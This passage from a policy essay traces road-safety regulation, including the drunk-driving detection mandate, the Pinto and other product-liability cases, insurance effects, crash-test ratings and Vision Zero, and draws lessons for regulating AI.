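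That answers the claim about remote control better than the concern about privacy. A law that doesn't authorise data collection may still allow it, and a car that checks whether its driver is drunk could easily keep a record that police or insurers would want to see. A rule could require the car to delete each reading at once, but NHTSA has not proposed one. The agency lists privacy and cybersecurity among the issues it must settle before it proposes a standard. The law also requires a car to stop or restrict an impaired driver, so people can still object that a machine may wrongly keep someone from driving, even if no data leave the vehicle.

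### Where the mandate stands

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against defunding the mandate, The Dallas Express reported. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for an amendment that would block the mandate but keep money for research, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing, and Urban Development Appropriations Act* (2026). According to MADD, the amendment provides only that the transportation secretary "may study" the technology.

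MADD says the mandate would save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully implemented, citing an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026) reports NHTSA's count of 11,904 deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes in 2024, so the technology would have to prevent more than four in five such deaths. That could happen only after nearly every car had a working system, many years after a rule took effect.

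The committee's amendment has not become law, so the mandate remains in force. Congress has not agreed on full-year funding, and a stopgap law keeps transport programmes running until 11 December 2026, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026) noted that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a standard in late October. The 2021 law allows the deadline to be extended by up to three years, to November 2027.

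Carmakers may install the technology before any rule requires it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to make features that address risky behaviour, such as impaired driving, part of the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. NHTSA is considering adding information about the technology to its own safety ratings. But a carmaker can earn credit in ratings for a system that only warns the driver, and buyers who drive drunk have little reason to choose a car that would stop them.

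## What did liability and insurance add?

Standards, breath tests and interlocks are meant to prevent injuries. Liability applies after an injury, when the injured person sues and a court decides who must pay. It may also prevent injuries, because a firm or driver that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it. On the road, this effect is much less certain than that of seat belts.

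### Negligence, strict liability and design defects

Someone is negligent if they injure another person by failing to take reasonable care. Courts decide what care was reasonable for a manufacturer by weighing the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of avoiding it. Suppose adding a $10 part to a car would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury that costs $500,000. The expected harm is $50 per car, so leaving the part out would probably be negligent. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be $5 and the manufacturer would have a good defence.

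Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. This is simple when one car leaves the factory with a cracked wheel, because the court can compare it with the sound ones. A design defect is present in every car of that model, so courts usually compare the design with a safer one that the maker could have used at a reasonable cost. This involves much of the same weighing of risk against cost that negligence requires.

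In Daly v. General Motors (1978), the California Supreme Court applied comparative negligence to strict liability for products, so a court can reduce an injured driver's award by the driver's share of the blame.

### A duty to strangers, and a duty to expect crashes

In the early twentieth century, an American carmaker could often argue that it owed a duty of care only to the car's direct buyer, usually a dealer. The New York Court of Appeals rejected that argument in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916). Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and he was thrown out when a wheel made of defective wood collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it.

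Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a car with a weak wheel was almost certain to hurt someone. Buick knew that people other than the dealer would ride in the car, because it had three seats and the dealer had bought it to resell. Buick's rule would have protected only the dealer, who was almost sure not to use the car. Cardozo concluded that Buick's duty to build the car carefully came from the law and did not depend on a contract.

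Buick also could not rely on its supplier's reputation. The dissenting judge pointed out that the supplier had already provided 80,000 wheels and none had turned out to be made of bad wood, but the majority held that the maker of the finished car had to run simple tests on its parts. The majority left open whether the wheel company could be liable too, a question that matters for AI developers whose models other firms build into products.

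MacPherson's wheel had caused his accident, but for another fifty years carmakers could argue that they were not liable for a design that only made a crash worse. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 1966, reasoning that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose, even if the maker could foresee them.

The Eighth Circuit's *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968) took the opposite view. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair, the car Nader had criticized, when a head-on collision drove the steering shaft back into his head. He blamed the design for his injuries but not for the collision. The court replied to General Motors that some cars will inevitably crash when people drive them on real roads, and cited estimates that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars would at some point be in a crash that injured or killed someone. One of its sources was an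 article William Haddon co-wrote.

Under this duty, a carmaker must take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of injury in a crash, but it does not have to build a crash-proof car. It pays only for the harm the defect adds. If the collision alone would have caused $20,000 of injury and the steering column raised this to $100,000, the maker owes $80,000. General Motors objected that nobody could reliably separate the two amounts. The court thought this was difficult but no reason to leave the victim with nothing, since juries already divided damages in other kinds of cases.

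Later courts had to decide how far the duty in *Larsen* went. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), the Fourth Circuit stressed that the test was unreasonable risk, not foreseeability, because almost every kind of crash had already happened and was therefore foreseeable. A foreseeability test would have required manufacturers to build a crash-proof car, which the *Larsen* court had said they need not do. *Green v. Volkswagen of America Inc* extended the duty beyond the people in the vehicle, to a child playing near a parked Volkswagen bus. Liability can therefore protect bystanders, whom American vehicle standards long neglected.

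*Larsen* sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the Corvair was defective. The ruling also came too late to explain the safer steering columns that account for almost 80,000 of the lives saved in Kahane's estimate. General Motors had begun installing them in its 1967 models, and the federal standard took effect in January 1968, two months before the ruling. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to the change before then.

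### The Pinto and its famous memo

In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when a car hit it from behind at about 28 to 37 mph. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. A jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld that result in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981).

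According to the court, the Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle with only 9 or 10 inches of space to crumple, close to exposed bolts that could pierce it. In Ford's own tests, impacts at 21 mph pierced the tank this way. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a collision like Gray's. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that top management knew about the danger and went ahead to save money.

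This is the version of the facts most favourable to the victims, which an appeal court has to adopt when a jury has found for them. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that Ford never made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car. They see the Pinto as the routine product of separate parts of a large organisation. The two accounts are closer than they sound. Copp described engineers who worried about the tank but said management would not change the design if it cost money. A company can produce a dangerous car in that way without ever formally deciding to. The court still held Ford responsible, because executives who could have changed the design had let it go ahead.

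Most retellings of the Pinto case rely on an internal Ford cost-benefit analysis that has little to do with this evidence. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford waited eight years to improve the car because the analysis showed that earlier changes would not be profitable. The magazine printed the figures separately, in *11 vs burn death* (1977).

| Item | Number | Amount each | Total |
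|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million cars and light trucks | $11 | $137.5 million |

The $200,000 per death in Ford's memo was NHTSA's figure for what a death cost society, mostly in lost earnings. The memo contains no estimate of lawsuit costs, although Motor1's *Expert Says Ford Knew the Pinto Would Explode Before It Was Recalled* repeats the usual account that Ford compared the price of a repair with the cost of lawsuits and found it cheaper to let people burn. The memo's heading refers to fuel leaks in a rollover test, whereas Gray died in a rear-end collision, and the 12.5 million vehicles it covers are several times the number of Pintos on the road. Oxford University Press' *Cost-benefit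 analysis*, a companion page to a textbook, says Ford sent the memo to NHTSA, which makes it an argument against a regulation rather than a plan for one model.

None of this clears Ford, because the appeal court relied on two other internal reports, from September 1970 and April 1971, about proposed federal limits on fuel leaks. The second dealt with the money Ford would save by putting off even minimal fixes, and managers discussed it at a product review meeting.

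The memo's method also resembles the test for negligence, which compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The memo's conclusion depends heavily on the value it assigns to a life. With the other figures unchanged, the rule's benefits would have equaled its costs at about $690,000 per death, or roughly $5 million in today's money. The US Department of Transportation now uses a value of more than $13 million. The estimate of lives saved is also uncertain. NHTSA first credited its fuel-system standard with preventing 400 deaths a year, but a later evaluation found fewer fires in car crashes and no effect on deaths.

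Ford complained that the punitive award was far larger than any regulatory fine. The federal maximum was $1,000 per vehicle and $800,000 for a related series of offences. The court answered that such fines were too small to deter a mass producer, so punitive damages were needed. But the reduced award was also small for Ford, at about 0.05% of its net worth. The court's own figure for this share is roughly ten times too low.

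With more than two million Pintos on the road, the $15.30 package would have cost more than $30 million. Ford owed Grimshaw and the Gray family a total of about $6.6 million. On financial grounds alone, Ford would have had to expect about five such judgments to justify the changes, though the jury's original award of $125 million would have been enough on its own. Ford faced more than a hundred suits over rear-end collisions in the Pinto, so the threat was real by the late 1970s. In June 1978, four months after the verdict, it recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars. The verdict was not the only pressure on Ford, because NHTSA had been investigating the tank and the press had made it notorious.

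### Bars that serve drunk customers

A drunk driver may have too little money or insurance to pay for a serious injury. Many American states also let the victim sue the bar that served the driver, which is called dram shop liability. The rules differ, but the victim usually has to show that staff served someone who was under age or obviously drunk.

Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues reviewed the research on these laws in 2011. The median study of alcohol-related road deaths found 6.4% fewer where bars were liable, with reductions ranging from 3.7% to 11.3%. It is some reassurance that every estimate showed a reduction, but the studies compared states and time periods rather than running experiments. States that made bars liable may also have been getting tougher on drink-driving in other ways.

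Texas offers a clearer test. Courts there opened the way to such suits in 1983 and 1984, before the legislature had passed a law on the subject, and the cases received wide publicity. Alexander Wagenaar and Harold Holder found that single-vehicle night crashes with injuries fell by 6.5% after the first case and by a further 5.3% after the second. No new penalty for drivers took effect with either case, so changes in how bars served customers are a plausible cause. Publicity may also have made drivers more careful.

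Bar staff, unlike the police, can see how much a customer has drunk before the customer reaches the car. Liability gives the bar a reason to act on what its staff see. The 2011 review looked separately at police enforcement of the rules against serving drunk people and found too few studies to reach a conclusion, so it does not show that suing bars works better than inspecting them. Neither measure addresses people who drink at home.

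### Does insurance make drivers careless?

If liability deters drivers, insurance should weaken that deterrent, because the insurer pays most of the bill. Economists call this moral hazard. There are reasons to expect it to be small, since careless drivers also risk injury and insurers raise premiums after a crash. Compulsory insurance might even reduce crashes if it makes driving too expensive for the people most likely to crash.

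In a 2004 paper, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia examined American states from 1970 to 1998. Compulsory insurance laws reduced the number of uninsured drivers, as intended, but the increase in insurance appeared to raise road deaths. They used the same instrumental-variables method as Cohen's belt study with Einav, so the result depends on the laws having no other connection with deaths. The data are also weaker, because researchers have to infer the share of uninsured drivers from insurance claims.

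Even if the finding is right, it is not a good argument against compulsory insurance. The main purpose of compulsory insurance is to make sure that victims get paid, and they would get very little by suing a driver who has no money.

No-fault insurance allows a more direct test. Under this system, which several American states adopted in the 1970s, injured people claim medical costs from their own insurer, whoever caused the crash. They can sue the other driver only if the injury is serious enough or expensive enough to treat. If the threat of a lawsuit makes people drive more carefully, restricting lawsuits should lead to more crashes.

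The economist Elisabeth Landes estimated in 1982 that no-fault insurance raised fatal accidents by 2% to 5% in states with moderate restrictions on lawsuits and by as much as 10% to 15% in states with the strictest. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety re-examined the question in 1986 with more years of data and did not find the increase. In 2001, David Loughran of the research organisation RAND found no significant effect on fatal accidents, but Cummins, Phillips and Weiss found more deaths under no-fault after allowing for the possibility that states with particular accident problems were more likely to adopt it. Cohen and Dehejia also found an increase.

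The disagreement is partly about that adjustment. A state might choose no-fault because rising accidents had made insurance expensive, and a simple comparison would then mislead. Correcting for this requires a factor that influenced the choice of law but not accidents, and such factors are hard to find. Landes's larger estimates are also hard to believe because no-fault laws generally still let families sue over a death. For those estimates to be right, drivers would have to become much more careless about fatal crashes after a change that mostly limited suits over minor injuries. The studies don't settle whether there is a small effect.

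There is even less evidence on carmakers. In 1991, John Graham studied several improvements in car design and found little sign that the growth of product liability had been necessary for them. Regulation, publicity and demand from buyers were usually acting at the same time. Liability may have had better results with bars because a barman can simply refuse the next drink, while a carmaker needs years to redesign a model.

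### When a federal standard blocks a lawsuit

Under the 1966 Act's savings clause, which the Eighth Circuit quoted in *Larsen*, compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability" under the common law, the body of law that judges develop through their decisions. On this reading, federal standards are a minimum, and a jury can find a car's design defective even if the car meets all of them. But the Act also stops states from setting their own standards on a matter that a federal one covers, and a verdict that a car should have had an airbag has much the same effect as a rule requiring one.

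The Supreme Court faced this conflict in Geier v. American Honda (2000). Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree while wearing her seat belt, and argued that the car was defective because it had no airbag. Elizabeth Dole's rule on passive protection did not yet cover every new car, and it let carmakers install automatic belts instead of airbags.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that federal law blocked the suit. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that the savings clause preserves ordinary lawsuits, but not those that conflict with the purpose of a federal rule. The government had deliberately sought a gradual introduction and a mix of devices, partly to avoid another public revolt like the one against the interlock. A legal duty to install airbags at once would have defeated that plan. Justice John Paul Stevens replied for the dissenters that the rule was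 a minimum and that lawsuits would have brought airbags into cars sooner, which was the government's ultimate goal.

Williamson v. Mazda (2011) looked similar but had the opposite outcome. Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan while wearing a lap belt in an inner rear seat. Relatives in the same vehicle who had lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The federal standard let manufacturers install either type of belt in that seat, so Mazda argued that a lawsuit could not take that choice away.

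The Court disagreed, with no dissents, in another opinion by Breyer. The government had allowed lap belts in those seats mainly because it doubted that shoulder belts were worth the cost there. It did not want to preserve a variety of belts for its own sake. If every option in a standard blocked lawsuits, the savings clause would have very little effect.

After these two cases, whether a federal safety rule blocks a lawsuit depends largely on why the regulator left makers a choice. The government's view carried weight both times. It told the Court that Geier's suit would interfere with its policy and that Williamson's would not. A regulator that wants courts to be free to demand more than its rule requires can help by recording that the rule is only a minimum. The same would apply to a federal AI rule that let firms choose between safeguards.

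### Crash tests that anyone can read

Public ratings put pressure on carmakers without a lawsuit or a mandate. In the late 1970s, car executives still believed that safety did not sell. Jack Gillis, who worked at NHTSA, ran focus groups and found that buyers ignored safety because they assumed that the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were about equally safe.

NHTSA was already crashing cars into a barrier at 30 mph to check that they met its standards. Joan Claybrook, who led the agency under President Carter, could not require carmakers to pass at a higher speed without a long rulemaking process, but she could run the test at 35 mph and publish the results. A car at 35 mph carries about 36% more energy than one at 30. Most cars failed in the first edition of *The Car Book*, which Gillis put together before Carter left office in January 1981. The tests later became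 the government's five-star ratings.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has published crash tests since around 1970. The insurers that fund it pay for repairs and injuries, so they gain if cars become safer. In an early series, the institute crashed 1970 and 1971 models at low speed and told a Senate subcommittee that the newer cars cost much more to repair. It has since added harder tests whenever most cars did well on the old ones.

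Crash-test scores correspond to how well cars protect drivers in real collisions. In a 1994 study for NHTSA, Kahane found that in head-on collisions between cars of similar weight, drivers of cars with good scores were 20% to 25% less likely to die than drivers of cars with poor ones. It is harder to tell how much of the later improvement the ratings caused, because carmakers were adding airbags in the same years, partly under a federal mandate.

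Carmakers sometimes strengthen only the part of a car being tested, which is a clearer sign that ratings change designs. In 2012 the institute introduced a test that crashes the driver's-side front corner into a barrier, and companies strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one protected the passenger as well as the driver. The institute then began rating the passenger's side too, and makers had to strengthen both.

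Ratings also become less useful if nobody updates them. By 2021 so many cars did well in the American government's five tests that its star ratings did little to help buyers compare them. The European programme, which carmakers cannot join, had 21 tests. It also rated protection for pedestrians and cyclists, which gave carmakers a commercial reason to protect people who were not their customers. By its own estimate, the programme helped save more than 78,000 lives in its first 20 years, though European regulations were also becoming stricter over that period.

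Kevin Frazier, who also co-wrote the R Street essay on driverless cars, proposes a similar body for AI and other new technologies in The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*. He argues that crash tests turned safety from a burden into a competitive advantage, and that a testing body could start work sooner than a new agency, whose rules the courts might strike down. He also wants the body to require companies to submit their products, a power the insurers' institute has never needed because it can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the maker.

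## In what order did the measures come, and did the order matter?

The American dates don't fit the tidy version of road-safety history, in which engineers first made cars safer, police then made people behave, and courts assigned liability for the harm that remained. If that version were accurate, it might suggest an order for AI measures too.

### The American sequence

The table lists the main US measures by the date of the rule. A remedy counts as known once someone had sold it, tested it or shown why it should work, though this is partly a matter of judgment. For a state law, "wide effect" usually means that every state had it. For the last three devices, it means that 95% of registered vehicles have them. Those dates come from projections by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body, as reported in Automotive Fleet.

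| Measure | Kind | Remedy known | Rule | Wide effect | Years, known to rule | Years, rule to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on drunk driving | Enforcement | 1904 | 1910 (New York) | From 1983 | 6 | 73 |
| Carmaker's duty to people other than its direct buyer | Liability | – | 1916 | Unclear | – | – |
| Belts in new cars | Technical fix | 1958 | 1968 | 1988 | 10 | 20 |
| Duty to design for crashes | Liability | 1942 | 1968 | Unclear | 26 | – |
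| Belt wearing by adults | Enforcement | 1968 | 1984 (New York) | 1988 | 16 | 4 |
| Drinking age of 21 | Enforcement | 1970s | 1984 | 1988 | About 10 | 4 |
| Airbags in all new cars | Technical fix | 1976 | 1998 | Gradual, as owners replaced cars | 22 | – |
| 0.08 alcohol limit | Enforcement | About 1950 | 2000 | 2005 | About 50 | 5 |
| Electronic stability control | Technical fix | 1995 | 2007 | 2029 | 12 | 22 |
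| Rear cameras | Technical fix | 2005 | 2014 | 2039 | 9 | 25 |
| Automatic emergency braking | Technical fix | 2016 | 2024 | 2045 | 8 | 21 |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. The date for airbags is 1976, when the transportation secretary found passive protection workable and affordable. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, an essay comparing carmakers with technology companies, dates viable airbags to the 1950s, which would roughly double the delay. The date for drunk driving is 1904, the year of the first scientific report on drinking by operators of "motorized wagons", cited in *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems* (Voas and Fell, 2011).

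On paper, the United States had laws against drunk driving decades before it had federal safety standards for vehicles. New York banned drunk driving in 1910, and in 1916 its highest court made carmakers liable for negligence to people who hadn't bought directly from them. The first federal vehicle standards took effect only in 1968. New cars then had seat belts for 16 years before any state required adults to wear them.

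The simple account of the order is more accurate if we date each measure by when it started to work. Kahane estimates that safety equipment was already preventing 8.7% of deaths among vehicle occupants in 1975, before the belt laws and the large fall in drunk driving. Liability is hard to place in this order because nobody has clearly shown how much it changed car design.

Some measures had to come before others. Cars needed seat belts before states could fine people for not wearing them, and police couldn't test drivers at the roadside until there was an accurate handheld breath tester, which Voas and Fell date to the 1960s and 1970s. Public opinion didn't always have to change first. States toughened their drink-driving laws after people had become angry about drunk drivers, but New York passed its belt law when only about one person in six there wore a belt.

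### Countries that used another order

Norway and Sweden set alcohol limits for drivers long before either country had many cars, and the Australian state of Victoria required people to wear seat belts in 1970. Evans's *Traffic Fatality Reductions* lists yearly road deaths for 26 countries, which we can use to check whether deaths fell sooner in these places. The percentages below come from those figures.

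| Country | Early measure | Year of most deaths | Fall from peak by 1979 | Fall from peak by 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Alcohol limit, 1936 | 1970 | 22% | 70% |
| Sweden | Alcohol limit, 1941 | 1966 | 29% | 76% |
| Great Britain | Alcohol limit, 1967 | 1966 | 20% | 76% |
| Australia | Belt wearing, 1970 (Victoria) | 1970 | 8% | 66% |
| United States | Belts in new cars, 1968 | 1972 | 6% | 41% |

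Sweden and Norway set alcohol limits early, but their road deaths did not peak early. Deaths in Sweden kept rising for 25 years after the limit and peaked in the same year as in Britain, which did not yet have one. In Norway they rose for 34 years. Of the 26 countries, 21 had their worst year between 1966 and 1975, which suggests that they shared causes other than the order of their laws. Evans mentions better traffic law and populations that had grown used to cars.

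Ross traces the Scandinavian limits to a strong temperance movement. They had little to do with crash research. One member of the Norwegian parliament said that drunk drivers caused at least 75% of the most serious accidents, a claim that seemed inconsistent with the annual reports of the Oslo police. The law attracted so little attention that Norway's two leading motoring journals did not mention it in 1936 or 1937.

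Four decades later, the limit still had not stopped the most dangerous drivers. In two small Norwegian studies from the 1970s, covering 69 and 133 drivers killed in crashes, 45% and 32% were over the limit, while roadside surveys found only 1% to 3% of drivers above it. Harold Votey, who built statistical models of crashes in both countries, argued that enforcement reduced crashes. But Ross points out that Votey's data began after the limits took effect, so they can't show what the limits themselves achieved.

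Australia's road deaths peaked in the year Victoria introduced its seat belt law. But Victoria is only one state, and by 1979 Australian deaths had fallen hardly more than American ones, even though few Americans wore belts. Belt laws may still have worked, because these figures are counts, and growth in driving could have hidden a large benefit. Comparing Victoria's deaths per mile with those of states that acted later would be a much better test.

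In the 1970s, no country with usable data had fewer deaths per kilometre driven than the United States, not even Norway and Sweden, which had long had legal alcohol limits. By 2011 the United States ranked 13th of 19 countries. Its rate had fallen by 77% since 1970, while Britain's had fallen by about 90%. Britain's seat-belt law came less than two years before New York's, so an early start on seat belts can't explain much of that gap.

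Evans blames American safety policy for the country's lag. Robertson (2014), in *Science and public health principles used to reduce road deaths*, replied that one cannot infer causes from national trends without adjusting for other risks and specifying what each country did. That is a fair objection to the causal claim, but the gap is real and has kept growing. *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*, a study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that road deaths per person rose 22.5% in the United States from 2013 to 2022, compared with a median fall of 19.4% across 27 other rich countries.

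A committee of the US National Academies had the same difficulty when it looked for lessons abroad. It found that deaths had fallen by 52% in France and 39% in the United Kingdom from 1995 to 2009, against 19% in the United States, and that no American state had matched the typical speed of improvement elsewhere. But *Achieving Traffic Safety Goals in the United States* reports that in most cases the committee could not fully verify what foreign agencies said about the effects of their programmes. Comparisons like these can count against a strong claim, such as that an early alcohol limit brings an early fall in deaths, but they can't be used to measure the effect of any one law.

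### What moved governments

Crash data mattered less than one might expect. According to the Australasian College of Road Safety (ACRS), until the 1950s and 1960s governments relied on opinion and guesswork, and mostly tried to educate and punish "irresponsible" drivers. In Britain, though, new findings on crash risk led the British Medical Association to campaign for the 1967 drink-driving limit and to win over the transport minister, Barbara Castle.

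But governments have also acted on incomplete evidence and refused to act on evidence that looked stronger. GAO's *Highway Safety* (1999) found no conclusive proof that a 0.08 limit by itself reduced crashes, yet Congress pressed the states to adopt one a year later. In Britain, Sir Peter North's official review recommended a 0.05 limit in 2010, and most of those it consulted agreed. According to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *A brief history of drink-driving policy*, the government rejected the recommendation in 2011, saying that police should concentrate on the most dangerous drivers. Scotland's disappointing results with a 0.05 limit have since made that refusal look more reasonable.

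#### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

American politicians had a reason to avoid the subject of drunk driving. *Clinical Action against Drunk Driving* points out that Prohibition had failed so badly that anyone who raised it could easily be mocked as an enemy of alcohol. Bereaved parents were harder to dismiss in that way. Candy Lightner founded MADD in California in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving* describes her as a constant presence in legislators' offices and a regular guest on national television. Another group, Remove Intoxicated Drivers, had started in New York in 1978.

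Voas and Fell link this movement's growth to far more press coverage and a fivefold increase in the number of drink-driving bills in state legislatures. California already had a law against drunk driving by 1966, when the Supreme Court ruled on a blood test in a drunk-driving case from that state. *The Effectiveness of Drinking and Driving Policies for Different Alcohol-Related Fatalities* is therefore wrong to assert that no state except New York had such a law until 1980.

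Deaths fell as one would expect if attitudes to drinking had changed. *Epidemiology and Consequences of Drinking and Driving* reports that between 1982 and 2002 alcohol-related deaths fell by 33% while other road deaths rose by 43%. Safer cars or better hospitals would have reduced both. However, NHTSA first estimated national alcohol-related deaths in 1982, so this series can't show whether the decline had begun before MADD existed.

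It is also unclear how much of the fall MADD's laws explain. In an analysis that Voas and Fell cite, five kinds of state law, including the drinking age and the alcohol limits, account for 44% of the reduction in fatal crashes from 1982 to 2005. An older population with more women drivers accounts for much of the rest. The economist Darren Grant found that the laws had only a modest effect, according to Mother Jones. States might have passed some of these laws without MADD, in which case even the 44% overstates its contribution. But MADD may also have made drunk driving shameful, an effect that a count of laws would miss. Durna's *MADD (Mothers Against Drunk Driving), drunk driving Laws, and deterrence* starts from that possibility, because earlier research on the laws could not account for the decline.

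#### Money withheld from the states

American traffic law belongs mainly to the states, so Congress has often used highway money to influence it. It first did so in 1967, when a federal standard required states to make all motorcycle riders wear helmets or risk losing construction funds. Twenty-two states had such a law by the end of that year, and 47 had one by 1975 (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000, *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal in Arkansas and Texas*). Congress dropped the threat in 1975, and many states then weakened or repealed their laws.

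The drinking age followed the same pattern without the reversal. From 1984, a state that let people under 21 buy alcohol could lose part of its highway money. The Federal Highway Administration lists the penalty as 10% of several large grants. Every state had complied by 1988.

The 0.08 limit allows a rough comparison of rewards and penalties. In 1998 Congress offered extra money to states that adopted it. Sixteen states had the limit in mid-1999, and Automotive Fleet counted only 18 when Congress agreed on a penalty in 2000. NHTSA explains that a state without the limit would lose 2% of certain highway funds in 2004, rising to 8% in 2007, but would get the money back if it complied by then. Governing calculated that Iowa would lose nearly $5 million in the first year and almost $19 million by the last. All the states had the limit by 2005. The penalty came after years of campaigning, so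 it may not explain the whole change, but the reward was offered during the same campaign and achieved little.

#### Vision Zero

Sweden's parliament changed the aim of road policy in 1997 when it adopted Vision Zero, the principle that no death or serious injury on the roads is acceptable. People will make mistakes, so the system's designers, including road authorities, carmakers and those who set speed limits, must make sure that ordinary mistakes don't kill. Road users must still obey the rules, but if they don't, the designers have to take further steps. For example, they can limit speed to about 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians, since few people survive being hit at much higher speeds, and put barriers between opposing lanes on fast roads.

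This is a policy principle and doesn't by itself give an injured person a right to sue. It is closer to Haddon's thinking than to the idea that road safety depends on careful drivers. Applied to AI, it would make developers and deployers answer for mistakes they could expect users to make, such as confiding in a chatbot during a crisis. It fits deliberate misuse less well, because a fraudster is not making a mistake.

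Sweden's record since then is good but not exceptional. In Evans's figures, Swedish deaths fell by 40% between 2002 and 2011, ranking it 14th of the 26 countries. Sweden already had few deaths, and other countries copied some of its methods, so its middling rank is not evidence that Vision Zero failed. Adopting the name alone achieves little. The US Department of Transportation has adopted the goal of zero deaths, but *The Safe System Approach and technology* reports that some places use the label without all of the original practice, and that 40,990 people died on American roads in 2023.

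### Why the delays were so long

Lack of knowledge explains some of the delay. Ross thinks researchers did not firmly establish the danger of driving after moderate drinking until about 1950, so an American limit in the 1930s would have been a guess, as Norway's was. Engineers could build stability control in 1995, but regulators needed years of crash data to learn how well it worked. NHTSA issued its rule in April 2007 and gave carmakers until September 2011 to fit the system to every new light vehicle, Automotive Fleet reported.

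*Unsafe at Any Algorithm* emphasizes industry resistance, describing companies that first deny the harm, then say that too little is known to regulate, and then argue that buyers will demand safety if they want it. Carmakers did use such arguments, and MADD's president told *Governing* that the alcohol industry was behind much of the opposition to the 0.08 limit. But the essay goes too far in treating the market argument as always false, since buyers preferred airbags to automatic belts when the law allowed either. Industry also did not always seek delay, since General Motors and Chrysler backed belt-wearing laws to avoid airbags.

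Public resistance best explains the 16 years between requiring belts in cars and requiring people to wear them. People already knew that belts worked, and wearing one was free. The 1974 revolt against the seat-belt interlock also made officials cautious about airbags for years. In Britain, civil liberties objections kept random breath testing out of the 1967 Act, and the police still need a reason to test a driver.

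None of these explanations fits the delay in using sobriety checkpoints in the United States. The Constitution keeps police from breath-testing every driver they stop, but since 1990 the Supreme Court has allowed checkpoints where officers look for signs of drinking. Voas and Fell cite a review of ten studies in which such checkpoints cut alcohol-related crashes by about 20%. Yet only 24 states and Washington, D.C., ran them at least once a month. Police forces disliked them because the checkpoints needed many officers and produced few arrests, although one would expect few arrests at a checkpoint that deters drink-driving.

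### Does AI change too fast for this?

AI changes much faster than cars did. If a safeguard takes 12 years to become a rule and another 22 to spread, as with stability control, the AI system it was meant for will be gone long before then. On this argument, a government that waits for proof that each step works before taking the next will always be regulating old products.

California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks that the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how quickly a rule can go out of date. It would have covered a model only if its training both took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of training at that scale could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Models as large as those the bill was aimed at could then have fallen below its cost threshold.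 This weakness was partly political, because legislators under pressure had removed a clause that also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as these.

Much of the delay in road safety was also political. Belt laws and airbags came long after people knew what to do, yet every state raised its drinking age within four years once Congress threatened its highway money. The delay between a rule and its effect was physical, because old cars stay on the road. A developer that runs its own chatbot can change it for every user in a day, but it can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and those copies never wear out as old cars do.

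This reply is convincing about the delays after researchers knew a measure worked, but less convincing about how they find that out. Seat belts still work as they did in 1968 because the human body and the physics of a crash have not changed, so researchers could spend decades measuring their effect. A study of a chatbot safeguard may take two years and reveal little about the model on sale when the study is published. That favours rules that specify the result a safeguard must achieve, as vehicle standards do, because they can still apply after the product that engineers first tested has been replaced.

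## How are AI harms counted, and what do driverless cars show?

To find out whether a safeguard works, researchers need to know how many people were harmed and how much people used the product, both before and after the safeguard was introduced. American road-safety researchers have had both figures for half a century. Driverless cars are the only AI systems with anything similar.

### The census of road deaths

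NHTSA's Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) is a census of fatal crashes on American public roads since 1975. It includes every crash in which someone, inside or outside a vehicle, dies within 30 days. According to NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System*, trained analysts in each state take the facts from existing documents, such as police reports, death certificates and toxicology results, and code more than 170 items in a standard format.

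Deaths can be counted almost completely because they leave official records that minor crashes don't. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

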